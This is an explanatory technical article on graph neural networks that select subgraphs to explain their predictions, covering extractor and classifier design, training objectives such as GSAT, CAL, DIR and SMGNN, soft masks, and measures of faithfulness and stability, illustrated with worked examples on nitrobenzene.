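# Subgraphs selected by graph neural networks as explanations of their predictions: faithfulness and stability

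## Graph neural networks that predict from a selected subgraph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes and the edges that join them. Common uses include predicting the properties of molecules, recommendation and fraud detection. A standard GNN outputs a label without a reason for it, so some researchers have built GNNs that first select a small part of the input graph and then predict from that part, which can serve as the explanation. Papers call these subgraph-selecting GNNs self-explainable, self-interpretable or inherently interpretable. The explanation's value depends on whether it shows what the model uses to reach its prediction, and on whether the model selects the same part after retraining, after a slight change to the graph or on a second run.

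### A molecule as a graph

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens, NO2) on one of them. Without its hydrogens, it is a graph with nine nodes and nine edges: six ring bonds, one carbon–nitrogen bond and two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. In this example, each node's features are three numbers that record only its element: (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for nitrogen and (0, 0, 1) for oxygen.

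A GNN works on these lists by message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break each layer of the network into three steps. The layer computes a message along every edge, combines the messages that arrive at each node, and merges the result with the node's old list to make a new one:

new list of v = UPDATE(old list of v, AGG(messages from the neighbours of v))

In the simplest case, a message is the neighbour's list, and AGG and UPDATE are both plain sums. The nitrogen has one carbon and two oxygens as neighbours, so its list goes from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2). The ring carbon next to it has two carbons and the nitrogen as neighbours, so its list goes from (1, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 0). A second layer repeats the sums with the new lists, which makes the nitrogen's list depend on ring carbons two bonds away. After L layers, a node's list depends on all the nodes within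 L bonds and no others. The carbon at the far end of the ring is four bonds from the nitrogen, so after two layers its list is the same as it would be without the nitro group. Real GNNs add learned weights and a nonlinear function, but information travels in the same way.

In graph classification, the network outputs one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic. It combines the nodes' final lists of numbers into one by taking a sum, mean or maximum, and a few ordinary layers turn the result into class probabilities. By then, each node's list mixes in information from its neighbourhood, so nobody can directly read off which bonds mattered.

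### The extractor and the classifier

A subgraph-selecting GNN divides the job between two parts. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write the model as

f(G) = g(e(G))

where G is the input graph, e is the extractor, g is the classifier and f is the model as a whole. The extractor reads all of G and gives each edge a score between 0 and 1. (Some models score nodes instead.) A common recipe is to run message passing on G, join the lists of the two nodes at the ends of an edge, and put the result through a small network whose last step squeezes any number into that range. The scores then decide what the classifier receives, and the classifier runs message passing again on that and outputs the label.

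For nitrobenzene, the extractor might assign scores of 0.95 and 0.94 to the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, 0.60 to the carbon–nitrogen bond, and less than 0.2 to every ring bond. Under hard top-k selection with k = 3, the classifier receives only the nitro group and the carbon attached to it, and the other six bonds are removed. A soft mask keeps all nine bonds and uses the scores as their weights. Designers train the extractor and classifier together, usually with an objective that rewards correct labels and penalises passing too much of the graph to the classifier.

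The extractor and classifier are less separate in practice than in the formula. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention), a much-tested model, in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. Its extractor and classifier share one GNN and differ only in their last layers. CAL, another model of the family, fits the formula badly because its final prediction comes from a component that in effect receives the full graph at test time, as Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*.

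### Why built-in selection looked more trustworthy

The older approach is to explain a GNN after training it, with a separate post-hoc explainer. GNNExplainer, the best-known example, freezes the trained GNN and explains one prediction at a time. For nitrobenzene, it would assign each of the nine bonds an adjustable number between 0 and 1, multiply the bonds by these numbers, and tune the numbers by gradient descent so that the GNN still gives its original label with high probability. Penalties push the numbers towards 0 or 1 and keep their total small. GNNExplainer then removes the bonds whose numbers fall below a threshold, and the remaining bonds form the explanation, although the GNN made its original prediction from all nine.

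Post-hoc explanation has known weaknesses. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, 2022) showed that GNNExplainer can mark different edges of the same input graph on different runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that post-hoc methods struggle to capture how a trained network processes its input. Miao and colleagues argue that these methods struggle because a GNN trained on whole graphs has to judge fragments unlike anything in its training data, so its output on a fragment is a poor guide to what the fragment contains. Tuning the explainer further does not help. On a set of mutagenic molecules, two other post-hoc explainers, PGExplainer and GraphMask, picked good subgraphs in their first five to ten passes through the data and much worse ones later, even as their training loss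 fell. A user who did not already know the correct subgraph would not know when to stop training.

Built-in selection seemed to solve this problem. The classifier trains on the same kind of subgraphs it later receives, and edges that the extractor deletes cannot reach it, so the explanation appears faithful by construction. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) names loss of accuracy as a major drawback of such models. GSAT's results weaken this objection considerably. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, it reached 96.2% accuracy, against 95.7% for the same GNN without selection.

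But the argument that these models are faithful by construction covers only the classifier. The extractor takes the whole graph as input, and the prediction depends on both parts. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether these models are as faithful as their design implies, and it found limitations both in the models and in the available measures of faithfulness.

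### Plausible, faithful, stable

An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect or the ground-truth motif, which is the substructure that the makers of a dataset say determines the label. For example, chemists know that nitro groups can cause mutagenicity. If a model predicts that nitrobenzene is mutagenic and selects the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, the selection is plausible, whether or not the prediction is correct. Selecting three bonds on the far side of the ring would be implausible. A chemist can judge plausibility without knowing anything about the model.

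An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model uses to reach its prediction. Azzolin and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful explanation. Each of their graphs contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, and the label depends only on whether there are more red or blue nodes. An extractor can compare the red and blue counts, then select the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The classifier then only has to map each colour to its label. The model is always right, but its explanation never includes the red and blue nodes that it depends on. The usual tests of faithfulness delete or replace parts of the graph and record whether the prediction changes.

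An explanation is stable if it stays the same under changes that should not matter. Seed stability is the agreement between the subgraphs that models trained from different random seeds give for one input. (The seed fixes the starting weights, for example.) Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that such models give inconsistent explanations, which they attribute to redundancy, meaning the presence of edges that the prediction does not need. Input stability is the agreement between the subgraphs that a single trained model gives before and after a small change to the graph. One could test it by attaching an extra carbon to the far end of the nitrobenzene ring and checking whether the nitrogen–oxygen bonds still rank highest.

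Self-consistency also concerns a single model. The user feeds the selected subgraph back in and compares the second selection with the first. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, write the condition as h(G) = h(G_s), where h is the extractor and G_s the subgraph it selected from G. A model fails this test if it selects the nitro group with its carbon–nitrogen bond and then, given only those three bonds, drops the carbon–nitrogen bond. The model's weights are the same both times, but the messages differ because the ring has been removed.

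Explanations can be stable without being faithful. In the red-and-blue example, swapping the roles of green and violet gives an equally accurate model, so two training runs could produce opposite explanations for the same graph. If every run used the same convention, the explanations would be stable but just as unfaithful. Disagreement between seeds also does not show that either model's explanations are unfaithful, since the two networks may have learned to use different evidence. This argument is weaker for failures of self-consistency, where the disagreement is within one model.

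### The datasets that recur

Most experiments on these questions draw on a handful of datasets with a known or supposed ground-truth motif.

| Dataset | Graphs | Label | Ground-truth motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | Synthetic: a random base graph with one small motif attached | Which motif it is | The five-node "house" or the five-node cycle |
| Mutagenicity or MUTAG | Molecules | Mutagenic to a species of *Salmonella* or not | NO2 and NH2 groups in mutagenic molecules |
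| Benzene | Molecules | Whether there is a benzene ring | The ring |
| Spurious-Motif | Synthetic: a tree, ladder or wheel with a motif attached | Which of three motifs it is | The cycle, house or "crane" |
| MNIST superpixels | Images of handwritten digits, cut into patches | The digit | Patches with nonzero pixel values |

Two mutagenicity datasets are called MUTAG. The one used by Ying and colleagues has 4,337 molecules, and later papers tend to call it Mutagenicity. The other is older and much smaller. Only mutagenic molecules that contain one of the two groups have a marked motif to serve as ground truth, so Miao and colleagues tested explanations only on those.

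The Spurious-Motif dataset shows how a faithful explanation can be implausible. The motif alone determines the label, but in the training data each motif appears with a particular base with probability b, which the experimenter sets (at b = 1/3 there is no correlation). In the test data, motifs and bases are paired at random. With b = 0.5, an ordinary GNN in Miao and colleagues' experiments classified 39.9% of the test graphs correctly, not far above the one in three expected from guessing. Presumably it had learned to rely on the base. A faithful explanation of its predictions would then highlight the base, and would be scored as wrong against the ground-truth motif.

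### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of plausibility is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ying and colleagues had already treated explanation as using scores to classify edges as inside or outside the motif. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif, with ties counting half. In nitrobenzene, with the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds as the motif and seven bonds outside it, there are 14 pairs to compare. If one ring bond scores higher than one of the motif bonds and the other 13 pairs are ordered correctly, AUC is 13/14, or 0.93. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Papers often report AUC multiplied by 100.

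On this measure GSAT made a strong case for built-in selection. Miao and colleagues trained every method from ten seeds and reported the mean AUC and its standard deviation:

| Method | Type | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Post-hoc | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 |
| PGExplainer | Post-hoc | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 |
| IB-subgraph | Built-in | 86.1 ± 28.4 | 91.0 ± 6.6 |
| DIR | Built-in | 82.8 ± 11.0 | 64.4 ± 28.8 |
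| GSAT | Built-in | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 |

In its original paper, PGExplainer scored 87.3 on MUTAG with a selected pre-trained GNN, which suggests how much the score depends on the network being explained. But the scores of the two older built-in models vary between seeds at least as much as those of the post-hoc explainers. All three built-in models select a subgraph, so GSAT's advantage must owe much to its training method.

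AUC depends only on the ranking of the edges. In later experiments by Tai and colleagues, GSAT reached an AUC of 99.3 on BA-2Motifs even though its average edge score was 0.74, so most of the graph still reached the classifier. Researchers also disagree about how much plausibility can prove. Tai and colleagues rely mainly on AUC, arguing that earlier work had checked the marked motifs against what models of this type use. Azzolin and colleagues trained models to output highly plausible explanations while relying on other attributes, and conclude that plausibility is no sign of trustworthiness. The two positions are compatible if the check holds for ordinary training, but a user who receives a finished model may not know how it was trained.

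Two models can also have the same AUC but select different irrelevant edges, so measuring stability requires comparing the selections directly. Jaccard overlap is the number of edges in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Structural Hamming distance, which Tai and colleagues used alongside AUC in their 2025 study of redundancy, is the number of edges in exactly one of the two selections. Suppose one training run selects both nitrogen–oxygen bonds and the carbon–nitrogen bond, and another selects both nitrogen–oxygen bonds and two ring bonds. The selections share two of five edges, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. The other three edges are each in only one selection, so the structural Hamming distance is 3. With soft masks, one can add up the absolute differences between the two scores of each edge, which equals the structural Hamming distance when every score is 0 or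 1.

Both numbers should be interpreted alongside the size of the selections. Two runs that each keep a different single bond have a distance of 2 and an overlap of 0. Two runs that each keep eight of the nine bonds, but leave out different ones, also have a distance of 2, but their overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. This is the lowest possible overlap for selections of that size, because any two of them share at least seven bonds.

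## How the extractor is trained to select a small subgraph

The training data contain graphs and their labels but don't show which edges matter, so the extractor has to learn its selection from the labels alone. The training objective therefore determines what counts as a good selection. Most of the objectives in use are several years old. For their 2026 study of self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues chose four models to represent the main designs: GAT (2017), CAL (2021), GSAT (2022) and SMGNN (2025).

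### From node lists to an edge score

With the plain sums used earlier for nitrobenzene, two layers of message passing on the complete graph give the nitrogen the list (4, 4, 4) and each oxygen the list (1, 2, 3). To score a nitrogen–oxygen bond, the extractor joins the two lists into one, (4, 4, 4, 1, 2, 3), and feeds it to a small network that outputs a single number, say 2.94. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns this into a score of 0.95. In symbols,

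p_uv = σ(MLP(h_u, h_v))

where h_u and h_v are the lists of the two end nodes and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the small network, which scores every edge in every graph.

A bond's score also depends on the surrounding atoms. In nitroethane, the nitro group is attached to a chain of two carbons instead of a ring. The carbon next to the nitrogen has one carbon neighbour instead of two, so the nitrogen's list after two layers is (3, 4, 4). The nitrogen–oxygen bonds can therefore get different scores in the two molecules, although the nitro groups are identical.

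The extractor computes its scores by message passing on the full graph, before it removes anything. A high score on a nitrogen–oxygen bond can therefore reflect ring atoms that the classifier never receives. Each score depends only on the part of the graph within message-passing range, but the scores together draw on the whole graph.

### An objective with two terms

Tai and colleagues write the common objective as

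maximise I(G_s; Y) − β R(G_s)

where G_s is the selected subgraph, Y is the label, R is a penalty on the selection and β sets the penalty's strength. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of the molecules in a dataset are mutagenic. The uncertainty about the label is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the selection contains a nitro group for every mutagenic molecule and for no other, it removes all of this uncertainty, and I(G_s; Y) is 0.69. If the selection is a plain carbon ring every time, I(G_s; Y) is 0.

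An exact calculation would require the true probability of each label given each possible subgraph, which nobody has. Miao and colleagues use a lower bound instead:

I(G_s; Y) ≥ E[ln P(Y | G_s)] + H(Y)

Here P(Y | G_s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, E is the average over the data, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, 0.69 in the example. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 gives a bound of ln 0.9 + 0.69 = 0.59. Training cannot change H(Y), so raising the bound is the same as lowering the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. The first term therefore rewards any subgraph from which the classifier can predict the label, whatever the reason.

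Keeping the whole graph is always among the best solutions for the first term alone, because a selection computed from G cannot contain more information about the label than G does. Any incentive to select a small subgraph must therefore come from the penalty or a fixed size limit.

### Attention without a penalty

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaced the plain sum in message passing with a weighted one. For each node i and neighbour j, a small network computes a number e_ij from their two lists. The layer then turns these numbers into weights that sum to 1 at each node:

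α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

where k runs over the neighbours of i and i itself. In nitrobenzene, suppose the nitrogen's numbers are 2 for each oxygen and 0 for the carbon and for itself. Its weights are then 0.44 for each oxygen and 0.06 for the other two. An oxygen has only the nitrogen and itself to weigh, so with the numbers 2 and 0 it gives the nitrogen 0.88. The same bond has a weight of 0.44 in one direction and 0.88 in the other, partly because the two atoms have different numbers of neighbours. It also has a new pair of weights in every layer, and in each of the parallel attention mechanisms that a layer may contain. Miao and colleagues point out how hard it is to combine so many weights into one selection.

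Veličković and colleagues aimed for accuracy and mention interpretability only as a possible benefit. The "GAT" in Tai and colleagues' tests is closer to a subgraph-selecting GNN. Like the original, it is trained only on the classification loss, but it uses the edge-scoring network described above, with one score per edge. Its loss does not penalize high scores, and its average edge score on Mutagenicity was 0.89.

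### The graph information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is an older principle from signal processing: compress the input as far as possible while keeping what predicts the target. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, applied it to subgraphs by using a second mutual information as the penalty:

maximise I(G_s; Y) − β I(G_s; G)

I(G_s; G) measures how much information the selected subgraph gives about the full graph. A bare nitro group gives little, since many molecules contain one. Adding the ring and whatever else is attached to it narrows down the possible molecules, and each extra nat of information adds β to the training loss.

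This penalty is hard to compute, so Yu and colleagues estimated it with an additional network. The network takes a graph and a subgraph, and learns to give high numbers to true pairs and low numbers to mismatched ones. The more easily it can separate the two kinds of pair, the higher the estimate of I(G_s; G). It has to be trained for several steps each time the extractor is updated. When Miao and colleagues ran this model, which they call IB-subgraph, 100 passes through one molecular dataset took about 150 hours, compared with 15 minutes for GSAT.

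Yu and colleagues' extractor gives each node a probability of belonging to the subgraph. Because training was unstable, they added a connectivity loss that favours compact selections. One part of this loss uses the share of bonds that lie inside the selection rather than crossing its boundary, with each inside bond counted twice, once from each end. If the selection is the nitrogen and both oxygens, the two bonds inside count as 4 and one bond crosses, so the share is 4/5. If it is the two oxygens and the far ring carbon, no bond lies inside and the share is 0. The loss pushes the share towards 1, which helps when the evidence is a single connected motif but hurts when it is spread over the molecule.

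The penalty limits the selection, but the classifier also receives information from outside it. The model represents the subgraph by adding up the selected nodes' lists, which come from message passing on the full graph. The nitrogen's list already includes information from the ring, so some of that information reaches the classifier even when the selection contains only the nitro group.

### GSAT and the resting score

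GSAT, by Miao and colleagues, keeps the bottleneck objective but changes how the model meets it. The penalty, I(G_s; G), equals H(G_s) − H(G_s | G), the uncertainty about the selection minus the uncertainty that remains once the graph is known. In IB-subgraph, the graph determines the selection, so the second term is zero and the model can reduce the penalty only by making the selections less varied, which favours small ones. GSAT instead makes the selection random during training by keeping each edge with a probability equal to its score p, so the same graph gives different selections on different passes.

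A random selection also allows a simple upper bound on I(G_s; G). Miao and colleagues compare the extractor's probabilities with a fixed reference, called the prior, in which every edge has the same probability r of staying. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each edge contributes

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

With r = 0.7, an edge scored 0.9 adds 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.12 nats. An edge scored 0.1 adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) = −0.195 + 0.989 = 0.79 nats.

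| Score p | Penalty at r = 0.7 | Penalty at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

The penalty is zero at p = r, so if an edge doesn't help the prediction, its p moves towards r. Miao and colleagues started r at 0.9 and lowered it by 0.1 every ten passes through the data, to a final value of 0.5 for BA-2Motifs and MUTAG and 0.7 for their other datasets. At r = 0.7, the penalty for always deleting an edge (p = 0) is more than three times as large as the penalty for always keeping it (p = 1).

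A little calculus shows what a GSAT score measures. Let D be the average classification loss with the edge dropped minus the average loss with it kept. If training could set each score freely, the best p would satisfy

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(r/(1 − r)) + D/β

Miao and colleagues set β to 1 divided by the number of edges, which is 1/9 for nitrobenzene. With r = 0.7, an edge gets a score of 0.93 if removing it would raise the classification loss by 0.2 nats, and 0.28 if removing it would lower the loss by the same amount. An edge with no effect gets 0.70. Actual scores will differ because one small network has to score all the edges of all the graphs, but edges that help the classifier more still get higher scores.

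At r = 0.7, a GSAT score of 0.7 therefore means that the edge makes no difference, not that it is fairly important. A score of 0.28 marks an edge that does make a difference. Miao and colleagues recommend ranking the edges by score and taking the top ones. This finds edges that help the prediction, but the edges at the bottom of the ranking are not simply those that the model ignores. On molecules, GSAT scores atoms and weights each bond by the product of its two atoms' values, so two atoms at r = 0.5 give their bond an average weight of 0.25.

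The resting score isn't visible in pictures of GSAT's explanations, because Miao and colleagues rescale the scores in each graph so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If the nitrogen–oxygen bonds score 0.95 and the ring bonds score between 0.70 and 0.72, the ring bonds' rescaled scores fall between 0 and 0.08. The ring bonds then almost vanish from the picture, although the classifier receives them at about 70% of full weight. Even if all of a graph's scores lay between 0.69 and 0.71, the highest-scoring edge would appear at full strength.

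On Spurious-Motif, Miao and colleagues often got a lower or more variable AUC when the prior r was close to 0, and they usually got the best results with r between 0.5 and 0.9. The penalty clearly helped the explanations. With b = 0.5, removing it cut the AUC from 79.8 to 66.0 and nearly tripled the standard deviation between seeds. Its effect on predictions was less consistent. With b = 0.9, the model classified 49.8% of the test graphs correctly without the penalty and 44.2% with it, though both figures varied by more than five points between seeds.

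Miao and colleagues also prove that if a motif determines the label, apart from noise unrelated to the graph, and each label corresponds to only one motif, then selecting that motif is optimal under the bottleneck objective for any β between 0 and 1. BA-2Motifs meets these conditions, but Mutagenicity does not, because NO2 and NH2 groups both lead to the same label. The proof concerns the exact objective, whereas GSAT trains on bounds on it.

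### Charging for size

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, introduced SMGNN, which combines a message-passing extractor with the size penalty of an older model, GISST. Tai and colleagues write its loss as

classification loss + β × |G_s| / |G|

where |G_s| is the sum of the edge scores and |G| the number of edges. If the three bonds around the nitrogen score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.60 and each ring bond scores 0.1, the sum is 3.09 and the penalty is β × 3.09/9, or 0.34β. Lowering any score by 0.1 saves the same amount, whatever the score was. An edge that does nothing for the prediction therefore drifts towards zero, and a low SMGNN score can mean what a reader would expect it to mean.

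Tai and colleagues found this difference in models trained on Mutagenicity, where the average edge score was 0.20 for SMGNN and 0.44 for GSAT. The two models ranked the edges about equally well, with AUCs of 98.1 and 99.0. But a score of 0.4 is high for an edge in SMGNN and ordinary in GSAT, so scores from models with different penalties are not on a common scale.

### Testing the part left behind

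A model can rely on a shortcut, such as the base in Spurious-Motif, even when the selected subgraph is small or compressed. CAL and DIR therefore use the unselected part of the graph during training.

Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, divide each edge between a "causal" graph and a "trivial" one. An edge with a causal score of 0.95 enters the trivial graph with a weight of 0.05, and CAL divides the nodes in the same way. Its loss has three parts:

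L = L_sup + λ1 L_unif + λ2 L_caus

L_sup is the classification loss for predictions made from the causal graph. L_unif penalises a second classifier for favouring any class when it is given the trivial graph. With two classes, the penalty is 0 if the classifier assigns each a probability of 0.5, and 0.51 if it assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. For L_caus, CAL adds the causal representation of one graph to the trivial representation of another, and a third classifier must predict the first graph's label from the sum. This favours causal representations that support the right prediction whichever trivial representation is added to them.

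The approach reduced reliance on shortcuts. On synthetic graphs in which 90% of the "house" motifs came with a tree, adding CAL to an ordinary GNN raised its accuracy on unbiased test graphs from 86.0% to 93.3%. Without the random pairing, most of the benefit disappeared on the biased datasets.

The loss is a weak guarantee, though, that the trivial graph holds no evidence. The second classifier is trained only to output equal class probabilities, and it can learn to do so for every input, whatever the trivial graph contains. The loss also has no term that penalizes the size of the causal graph. Sui and colleagues argue that the causal graph will not grow into the full graph, because earlier work found more information about the label in the causal part than in the whole. When the model computes the part from the whole, the part cannot have more mutual information with the label than the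 whole has, although a network may well find the smaller part easier to learn from. In Tai and colleagues' tests, CAL's average edge score was 0.67 on BA-2Motifs and 0.61 on Benzene.

DIR, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, needs no size penalty, because it always selects a fixed share of the edges, for example 40%. Its extractor scores an edge by multiplying the two end nodes' lists entry by entry, adding up the products and applying the sigmoid. DIR then stores the unselected parts of the training graphs and pairs each selection with leftovers from other graphs, a step that Wu and colleagues call an intervention. The objective is

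minimise (mean loss across leftovers) + λ × (variance of the loss across leftovers)

Suppose one way of selecting the subgraph gives losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 with three different leftovers, and another gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5. Both have a mean loss of 0.2, but the variances are 0 and 0.045, so training with DIR favors the first.

DIR trains its second classifier, unlike CAL's, to predict the label from the leftovers. During training, this classifier's output adjusts the prediction from the selection. If the extractor leaves out a nitro group, the second classifier can learn to use it, and swapping leftovers will then change the joint prediction and its loss. The objective thus discourages selections that leave out strong evidence. After training, DIR discards the second classifier and predicts from the selection alone.

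The interventions work less well when the shortcut is strong. In Miao and colleagues' experiments on Spurious-Motif, DIR's AUC was 78.2 with b = 0.5 but 49.1 with b = 0.9, no better than random scores. GSAT, which has no interventions, scored 78.5 and 72.0 at the same settings. The DIR results come from a rival group's rerun, in which DIR's accuracy was also lower than Wu and colleagues had reported. Even so, when a shortcut holds for 90% of the training graphs, the extractor has few examples that help it distinguish the shortcut from the true cause of the label.

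### What the objectives leave undecided

The size penalty and the GSAT penalty look different but share an ideal solution. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for a model with perfect accuracy and scores at their extremes, both losses are lowest exactly when the extractor selects the smallest subgraph that gives the right label. (For GSAT, the extremes are r and 1, so "unselected" edges still have a score of r.)

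The smallest such subgraph need not be unique. For example, dinitrobenzene is a benzene ring with two nitro groups. If one group is enough for the label "mutagenic", selecting either one gives the same classification loss and the same size penalty. Two training runs can therefore select different groups and both be optimal. None of the losses includes a term that compares the selection with that of another run, or with the model's selection for a slightly altered graph.

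A selection that is good under these losses may still be unfaithful. If the user deletes the selected nitro group from the same molecule, the other one remains and the prediction doesn't change. Azzolin and colleagues use a simpler case, a classifier that outputs "yes" when a graph has at least one edge. For a graph with several edges, the ideal selection is any single edge, but it scores zero on their measure of faithfulness because removing it never changes the answer.

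Training with CAL or DIR somewhat favours selecting both nitro groups, since one left out would still predict the label. But their extra terms act on auxiliary classifiers and recombined graphs. Neither these terms nor the classification loss measures which parts of the input the extractor relied on when it assigned the scores. In the red-and-blue example, selecting only the green or violet node achieves a perfect classification loss, and a size penalty would favour it over a faithful selection of the red and blue nodes.

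## Soft masks: predicting from a weighted graph

The training objective shapes the scores, but the way the model applies them determines how much of the graph reaches the classifier. GSAT, SMGNN and many other subgraph-selecting GNNs use the scores as a soft mask, which keeps every edge and weights it by its score.

### Multiplying messages by scores

With a soft mask, each layer of the classifier multiplies every message by the score of the edge it crosses. Take nitrobenzene with scores of 0.95 and 0.94 for the nitrogen–oxygen bonds, 0.60 for the carbon–nitrogen bond and 0.1 for each ring bond. With plain sums, the nitrogen's list after one layer is

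(0, 1, 0) + 0.60 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.95 × (0, 0, 1) + 0.94 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.60, 1, 1.89)

instead of (1, 1, 2). The carbon at the far end of the ring goes to (1.2, 0, 0) instead of (3, 0, 0). The output changes smoothly with every score, so gradient descent can adjust the scores. Deleting edges at a cut-off gives no such signal, because a small change in a score usually leaves the same edges in place.

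The ring can affect the prediction even if its bonds have low weights, which a user who is shown only the three bonds around the nitrogen may not realize. A weight of 0.1 shrinks a message to a tenth of its size, but the classifier's learned weights can multiply it by ten again. Many low weights can also add up to more than a few high ones. The MNIST superpixel graphs have about 590 edges on average. If 20 of them have a weight of 0.9 and the other 570 a weight of 0.1, the highlighted edges have a total weight of 18 and the rest a total of 57.

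Node features can reach the output without any edges. Suppose the extractor gives every ring bond a score of 0. Each ring carbon still keeps its own list, because the mask applies to edges. A classifier that adds up the lists of all nine atoms after one layer gets (6.60, 3.49, 3.89). Of the 6.60 in the carbon entry, 5 comes from carbons that no selected bond touches. The classifier could base its prediction on the number of carbons in the molecule, while the explanation showed only a nitro group and the carbon next to it.

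### Four conditions on the architecture

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) gives four conditions that stop or limit such leaks.

| Condition | Requirement | Leak in nitrobenzene without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard scores | Unselected edges have a score of exactly 0 | Ring bonds at 0.1 still carry messages |
| Explanation readout | The final sum or mean covers only the selected part | Carbons outside the selection add to the total |
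| Content features | The classifier starts from the raw node features | The extractor's list for the nitrogen already contains information from the ring |
| Local aggregation | Nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours | A "virtual node" linked to every atom carries information from the ring to the nitro group |

Of the models Azzolin and colleagues examined, GSAT, GISST, RAGE and LECI lack both hard scores and an explanation readout. Some versions of GSAT also use a virtual node. CIGA keeps only the top-scoring edges and reads out only the selection, but some versions pass the extractor's processed lists to the classifier.

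Azzolin and colleagues then built the missing conditions into each model. Soft scores make a strict explanation readout impossible, so they multiplied each node's final list of numbers by the average score of its edges. In nitrobenzene, this factor would be 0.83 for the nitrogen and 0.1 for the far carbon. They rated faithfulness from 0 to 100 by combining two tests: whether the output stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and whether it changes when the selected subgraph changes.

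The softened readout took little extra computation and usually improved faithfulness. On one synthetic motif dataset, it raised GSAT's faithfulness from 60 to 65 and left its accuracy at 90%. It improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and made no difference in four, excluding two datasets where the explanations tended to cover the whole graph. Giving CIGA's classifier raw features raised its faithfulness from 38 to 49 on another motif dataset.

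Hard scores had much less consistent effects. On molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, RAGE's faithfulness rose from 33 to 46 and its accuracy from 82% to 84%. But on a motif dataset, GSAT's accuracy fell from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness from 61 to 24. Azzolin and colleagues point to the difficulty of training with exact zeros. GSAT's penalty may add to the problem, since it pulls the scores of unhelpful edges towards 0.5 or 0.7 rather than 0.

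In the experiments with GSAT, GISST and RAGE, no version scored above 66 for faithfulness. The four conditions apply mainly to the classifier, and the extractor still reads the whole graph. For strict faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues also assume that the extractor selects the same subgraph whatever happens to the rest of the graph, and that the classifier gives different outputs for different inputs. Under these assumptions, changes outside the selected subgraph cannot affect the output, and every change inside it does. The red-and-blue model would be unfaithful even with hard scores, because it violates the first assumption: changing the colours of enough nodes switches its selection from green to violet.

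### Random weights in training, fixed weights in use

GSAT treats each score as the probability of keeping the edge, which requires a random draw for every edge during training. A plain coin toss would block learning. The loss depends on whether the edge stayed, and a tiny change in its score almost never changes the result of the toss, so there is no gradient to follow. Gumbel-sigmoid sampling gets around this by putting the randomness in a separate number:

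weight = σ((a + D)/τ), with D = ln U − ln(1 − U)

Here a is the extractor's output for the edge before the sigmoid, U is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature.

One of the nitrogen–oxygen bonds has a = 2.94, which gives a score of 0.95. If U is 0.5, D is 0, and at τ = 1 the weight is 0.95. If U is 0.02, D is −3.89 and the weight is 0.28. At τ = 0.1, the same two draws give weights very close to 1 and 0. The probability that a + D is positive equals the bond's score, 0.95, so at low temperatures the bond stays in about 95% of draws. The weight is a smooth function of a, so the extractor receives a gradient.

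At higher temperatures, the sampling does not really delete edges. For example, at τ = 1, an edge scored 0.5 gets a weight that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Designers who want deletions can add a "straight-through" step, in which the model predicts with weights of exactly 0 or 1 but computes the gradient as if the weights were continuous. This works in practice, but the gradient is approximate.

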